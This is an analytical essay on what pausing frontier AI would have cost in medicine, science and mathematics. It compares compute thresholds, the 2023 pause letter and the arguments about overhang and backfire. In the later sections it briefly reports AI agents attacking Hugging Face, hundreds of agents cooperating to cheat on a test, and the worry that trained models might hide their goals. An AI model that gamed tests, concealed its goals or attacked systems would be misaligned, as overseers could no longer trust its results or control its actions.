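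The co-scientist also took two days to produce a hypothesis about how bacteria share genes that researchers at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. It later emerged that the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer. The system may still have saved time by putting the pieces together.

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement of 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a new enzyme system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They found more than 200,000 genes for a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed repeated pieces of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement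 resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic could have used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

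Both accounts could be true, because Mestre could have found the system first and Claude could have rediscovered it independently. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's training data, and The Irish Times reports that the company did not describe its precise prompts.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, thought they deserved further investigation. Anthropic's chief executive said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

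If Mestre is right about the dates, scientists could find this system without a frontier model leading the search. Claude's main contribution would then be speed, since Anthropic says the same search would take an expert weeks or months. That speed would be valuable if Claude could repeat it across thousands of searches, but Anthropic has announced only one so far.

### OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased frontier model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contained 372 groups of results from them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

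Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours because of errors. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said OpenAI's mathematical advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* said the group had not endorsed them.

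Mathematicians were divided over the release too. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, so that others could judge the successes fairly. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was rubbish.

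A proof in Lean may not match the paper it accompanies, and a computer can't tell whether the result is new or important. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the same model's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

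Still, if each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 155 have a computer-checked proof. Even if many of the rest were wrong, this would be a remarkable advance. It is the best evidence in this inventory that newer general-purpose models can do research that earlier ones couldn't. But most of the results are in pure mathematics, and none has yet helped a patient.

### The examples under three compute limits

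The table shows whether a developer could have trained each system, or its base model, under a limit on training compute.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | about 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GraphCast | at most about 2 × 10²² | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Transpara | unpublished, almost certainly small | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
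| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Just over | Allowed | Allowed |
| C2S-Scale, from Gemma 2 | about 2.1 × 10²⁴ for the base model | Over | Allowed | Allowed |
| Evo 2, largest version | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over | Allowed | Allowed |
| AMIE, from PaLM 2 | about 7 × 10²⁴ for the base model | Over | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI Consult, using GPT-4o | unpublished, probably a few times 10²⁵ | Over | Probably over | Probably allowed |
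| AI co-scientist, using Gemini 2.0 | unpublished | Almost certainly over | Probably over | Unclear |
| Claude's enzyme search | unpublished | Almost certainly over | Almost certainly over | Probably over |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | unpublished | Almost certainly over | Almost certainly over | Probably over |

A limit of 10²⁴ without exemptions would have stopped several useful models that are far from the frontier. ESM3 exceeded that limit by just 7%, and its developers could presumably have trained a slightly smaller version. A limit of 10²⁵ would have allowed every biological model in the table and both of Google's adapted models.

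The compute used to train biological models may not stay below 10²⁵ FLOP for long. Epoch AI estimated that it had been growing about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the largest protein and DNA language models. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP a little over a year after Evo 2. A fixed limit that allows today's biological models could therefore block later ones. However, Epoch AI considers data the main constraint, which suggests that the limit would matter less than this growth rate implies.

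Developers can also do more with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which would have been legal under a limit of 10²⁵, beats GPT-4o by a wide margin on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions. Penda could probably use it in place of GPT-4o. But OpenAI used what it had learned from larger models to train gpt-oss-120B, so it might not have built such a good small model under that limit.

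### Whether newer models help patients

According to OpenAI, scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a model released about a year later. That is a large improvement on a test, but it doesn't show whether patients benefit. The most direct way to find out would be to give some patients' doctors an older model and others a newer one, and none of the trials here did that. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions, so their trial may understate what current models could do.

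The Penda studies suggest that other obstacles now matter more than the quality of the models. Korom and colleagues wrote that the most critical bottleneck in medical AI was "no longer better models" but putting them to use. Several of these researchers worked for OpenAI, which sells models, so their view carries some weight.

Their own results support it. In the first month, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 4%. Penda then sped up the tool, coached its staff and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The reduction rose to 13%, while the tool still used GPT-4o. The margins of error overlap, so part of this rise may be due to chance. Penda also preferred a fast model to a more capable but slower one, because advice is useless once the patient has left.

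Members of the public have even more trouble using good models. In a British trial of nearly 1,300 people, chatbots on their own identified a relevant condition in about 95% of written cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis for now, though he expects the models to improve.

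Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefits for patients was "much more challenging". A much better model might overcome some of this difficulty by asking clearer questions or explaining its advice more persuasively, but it couldn't supply a missing medicine or make a patient come back for a test.

Mathematics has fewer such obstacles, which may be why newer models have helped so much more there. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 on problems for gifted school students. Fifteen months later, another OpenAI model was producing research. It isn't clear how much of this progress came from larger training runs. OpenAI's results used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average, and a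 company can run an existing model for longer without training a new one.

### What narrow models could replace

Penda first tried a much simpler system without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for some common conditions into its medical records. Within a year, staff went from following national guidelines 40% of the time to more than 90%, though other improvements were also under way. This is a larger change than any AI Consult has achieved, but the two figures measure different things and Penda's staff started from a lower level. Penda turned to a general-purpose model because the decision trees couldn't cope with the variety of patients at a clinic.

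A narrow model often seems to be the better choice where scientists can specify the task and have enough data, as with protein shapes, mammograms and the weather. Narrow models are still improving. Latent Space's *ESM* describes new protein models from Biohub, a research organisation. The main one has six billion parameters, compared with ESM3's 98 billion.

Narrow models are much less useful for reading thousands of papers, talking to a patient or choosing which experiment to try next. Their advantage in mathematics has also shrunk. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later OpenAI's general-purpose model reached gold. A company could try to build a language model limited to medicine, but it would need broad language and reasoning skills to understand patients and research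 papers, and those skills would bring much of the general ability that worries critics.

### How large the missed gains might be

In the trial, the average estimate was that AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right and applies to all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year. A pause at today's frontier would not reduce that number, because GPT-4o already exists. Penda could also switch to one of the stronger models already on sale.

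A pause would take away the gains from models more capable than those of 2026, and nobody can measure those gains yet. The strongest argument that the gains would be large comes from mathematics, where a new model made a sudden difference. If something similar happened in biology, a more capable model might find treatments that neither people nor today's models would find for decades. C2S-Scale and the AI co-scientist give some reason to hope for this, but their results come from cells and laboratory tissue.

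Even then, drugs would take time to reach patients. A new drug typically takes more than ten years to get from discovery to approval, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. Saving a few weeks on a database search hardly changes that. A model that could predict which candidates would fail might change it a great deal, but it would probably need data from many more trials as well as more compute.

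A temporary pause would delay these gains, not cancel them. If larger models would eventually lead to a cure, a five-year pause would postpone it by at most five years, and by less if researchers found it sooner with existing or narrow models. The cure would still come too late for people who died of the disease during the delay.

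## What the 2023 pause would have stopped

No government or company adopted the pause that FLI asked for in 2023. Researchers have since estimated the training compute of most of that year's large models, so we can work out roughly which ones the pause would have stopped and whether they included medical AI.

### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. If they did not pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter said this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", and FLI wanted companies to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate.

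The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never defined "more powerful". Nine days after the letter, FLI responded to this complaint in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that training compute was a good proxy and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It didn't give a number for the threshold, and could hardly have done so, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

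The FAQs also described the target as models "larger than GPT-4", which many researchers would take to mean models with more parameters. Companies could easily have evaded a pause defined that way. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed the pause, predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that they would build models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently.

That leaves two more serious readings. On the compute reading, the pause covers any model trained with more compute than GPT-4. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of large models, puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. On the performance reading, the pause covers any model better than GPT-4. This is closer to the letter's wording but harder to apply before training. Whether a model counts as better also depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude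 2 was weaker than GPT-4 overall but scored 71% on a popular coding test on which OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4.

### The models of 2023

A six-month pause would have ended in late September 2023. The table lists the main models released during those months and three later ones that companies may have been training at the time. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, except the one for Llama 2. Epoch AI lists that model at up to 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about two trillion tokens, which gives roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

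| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Stopped on the compute reading? | Stopped on the performance reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat (SenseTime) | April 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | about 8 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
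| Titan (Amazon) | September 2023 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Too close to tell | Yes, if OpenAI's description is right |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, if Google's test results are right |

Gemini Ultra is the only model whose training the pause would clearly have stopped. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, and the finished model used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. The pause might have delayed its release by six months, from December 2023 to June 2024, or by less if Google had used the time to prepare data and test its computers.

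The pause might not have stopped any giant training run at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of an online debate about pausing AI, reports that most people thought companies needed more than six months of preparation before their next big run anyway. The pause might not have stopped Inflection-2 either. Training it on 5,000 H100 chips would have taken roughly five or six weeks at a typical speed, so Inflection AI could have started after the pause and still finished in November.

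The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute matters only for the last three models, because the first six are below even the lowest figure. If GPT-4 used as little as 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute reading would also have covered Inflection-2. If it used 4.4 × 10²⁵, Gemini Ultra was barely above that threshold. There may also have been large models that nobody outside the companies knew about, and *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) acknowledges this about its own count.

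### Medical and scientific projects in 2023

Several specialised projects were making progress in the same months. Google DeepMind was adapting AlphaFold into AlphaMissense, which predicts which mutations cause disease. Insilico began testing its lung drug on patients, and researchers in Sweden published the first results from the mammogram trial. The pause would not have stopped any of this work on either reading. The performance reading only makes sense if it refers to general ability, because the letter was about "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". AlphaFold would therefore not have been covered just because it is far better than GPT-4 at predicting protein shapes.

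Few scientists were working near GPT-4's scale. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about 0.5% of GPT-4's compute, by the end of March 2024. Sixty-nine were language models, including a few that worked with proteins. Universities had built only two of the 81 without a company. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI reports a later search for models with at least half GPT-4's compute, which had found 33 by mid-2025, none of them in biology.

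General-purpose models were also entering medicine. Google had adapted PaLM 2 into Med-PaLM 2, which answers medical questions, and some American hospitals were trying GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients. Both projects could have continued under the pause, because PaLM 2 used about a third of GPT-4's compute and the Future of Life Institute said the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

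The most likely medical loss is Med-Gemini, a group of medical models that Google announced in spring 2024. One of them, based on Gemini Ultra, scored 91% on questions like those in the American medical licensing exam, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. A pause might have delayed this model by up to six months. But the improvement is only in an exam score, and Med-PaLM 2 was already available for research.

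So it is wrong to claim that the pause FLI requested in 2023 would have halted medical AI. Its narrow scope also meant that it didn't address some dangers. As an example of what malicious people could do with AI, the FAQs mention a drug-design model that researchers had used in 2022 to design chemical weapons. The pause wouldn't have covered that model, because it was small and specialised.

### If the pause had lasted until now

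Critics had good reason to expect the pause to last longer than six months. FLI wanted safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and admitted that the necessary cooperation would take more than six months. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the online debate, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that companies required to prove their systems safe would not manage it in six months, and perhaps not in decades. He pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

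The two readings differ much more over a long pause. Besides GPT-4 itself, Epoch AI lists 32 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts 14 of them above GPT-4's compute, nine below and one about level, and gives no figure for the other eight. The nine include Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from early 2024 and trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 is far better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics, yet Epoch AI estimates that it took only a quarter of the compute. All three models would have been legal on the compute reading, but the performance reading would probably have stopped them.

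More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

**Medicine and science.** Seven of the 11 medical and scientific systems compared earlier would have been legal on either reading: AlphaFold 2, GraphCast, Transpara, ESM3, Evo 2, C2S-Scale and AMIE. The other four used later general-purpose models.

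- Penda Health's AI Consult used GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Penda could have used GPT-4 instead, but it was slower and more expensive. The large trial had not shown a clear benefit to patients even with GPT-4o.
- Google's AI co-scientist used Gemini 2.0. On the compute reading, Google could have tried the same method with Gemini 1.5 Pro, perhaps with worse results.
- Claude would not have found its enzyme system in 2026. The Copenhagen group says it already had.
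- OpenAI's mathematics is the clearest loss. About 155 results with computer-checked proofs came from a model that almost certainly used far more compute than GPT-4.

An extended pause would so far have set mathematics back a good deal and medicine only a little. The setback to medicine could have grown with each further year of the pause if larger models had begun to find drugs that smaller ones missed.

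**Risks.** On the performance reading, a lasting pause would have postponed nearly all the dangers that caused alarm in 2026. Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and the models behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July would not have existed. A superintelligence-only ban passed in March 2023 would have allowed all of these models. A pause on the compute reading would have protected less, because companies would have kept finding ways to do more with the same compute.

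This longer history is much less certain than the six-month one. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from its test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4o may have been under the limit. A bigger problem is that companies that couldn't train larger models would have worked harder on efficient ones, and a 2026 model trained with GPT-4's compute might be better than any that exists today with the same training compute.

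Progress below the limit might also have been slower. Developers of small models learn a lot from large ones, as OpenAI did when it made gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed with o1 how much a model could gain by reasoning at length. Investors might have put less money into chips, or moved some of it into narrow medical models. Nobody can work out the combined effect from a table of training runs.

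### Would a pause have backfired?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although thousands had signed the letter calling for one. Even people who feared AI thought such a pause might do harm.

One objection to the pause was that companies would catch up suddenly when it ended. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, so the first run afterwards could be a huge jump, with no intermediate models for researchers to learn from. This is known as an overhang. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 16-fold in ten years. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% in six months, and a little under threefold between March 2023 and the end of 2026.

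But companies can also buy more chips. By February 2025 xAI had trained Grok-3 with about 22 times GPT-4's compute according to *Compute-intensive models*, or about 17 times according to Epoch AI's *Training cluster size*. If a pause had ended that month and xAI had owned the same chips, it could have gone from GPT-4's level of compute to Grok-3's in a single step. It probably wouldn't have owned them all, since a company has less reason to buy 100,000 chips when it can't use them for a large training run. Governments could also raise a compute limit gradually, though Belrose doubts that politicians would manage this carefully.

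An overhang may have happened before. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* suggests that between 2010 and 2018 AI experiments were small compared with the computers available. When developers realised that larger models worked better, they scaled up quickly, then slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. If it is right, an overhang can produce several years of fast growth, which is worrying but gives people more time to react than an overnight jump.

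Belrose's second objection was that safety researchers would have had to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and, in her view, produced theories that were mostly useless or misleading. Other participants thought she was too optimistic about how much anyone had learned from newer models. They said a model trained to give polite answers might still have different goals and hide them.

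The events of 2026 give her argument some support. Nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents cooperate to cheat on a test by watching GPT-4, which was bad at long tasks. But researchers still had much to learn from GPT-4 in September 2023, so they would have lost little in a six-month pause. If the pause had been extended, their research would eventually have suffered, but people would also have benefited from not having those agents. Some participants therefore wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, which would require someone to know when that was.

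The third objection was that AI development would move to other countries. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to leave, or to work remotely for foreign laboratories, while other governments invested heavily to get ahead. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Judging by the compute figures, it seems to have been right. Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, had about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. The first Chinese model that Epoch AI puts above GPT-4 is GLM-4-Plus, which Zhipu AI released in August 2024, 17 months after the letter.

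A long pause by the United States and its allies alone would therefore have been hard to sustain by late 2024. China might have caught up sooner with more money and talent, or later with fewer American models to learn from. The pause's supporters mostly wanted an international agreement backed by controls on chip exports. Belrose thought governments would never agree to one, and that if they did, the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Astral Codex Ten argues that this fear is misplaced, because failed treaties usually either go unsigned or don't work.

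Even within one country, a voluntary pause could have put the less cautious companies in front. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that under rules that rely on honesty, the people most worried about the risks may drop out while the others race ahead. The Future of Life Institute had tried to prevent this by asking for a pause that was verifiable and included "all key actors". But in March 2023 no one had the inspectors or legal powers to verify and enforce such a pause. A government would have had to create them first, and Google could have finished training Gemini Ultra in the meantime.
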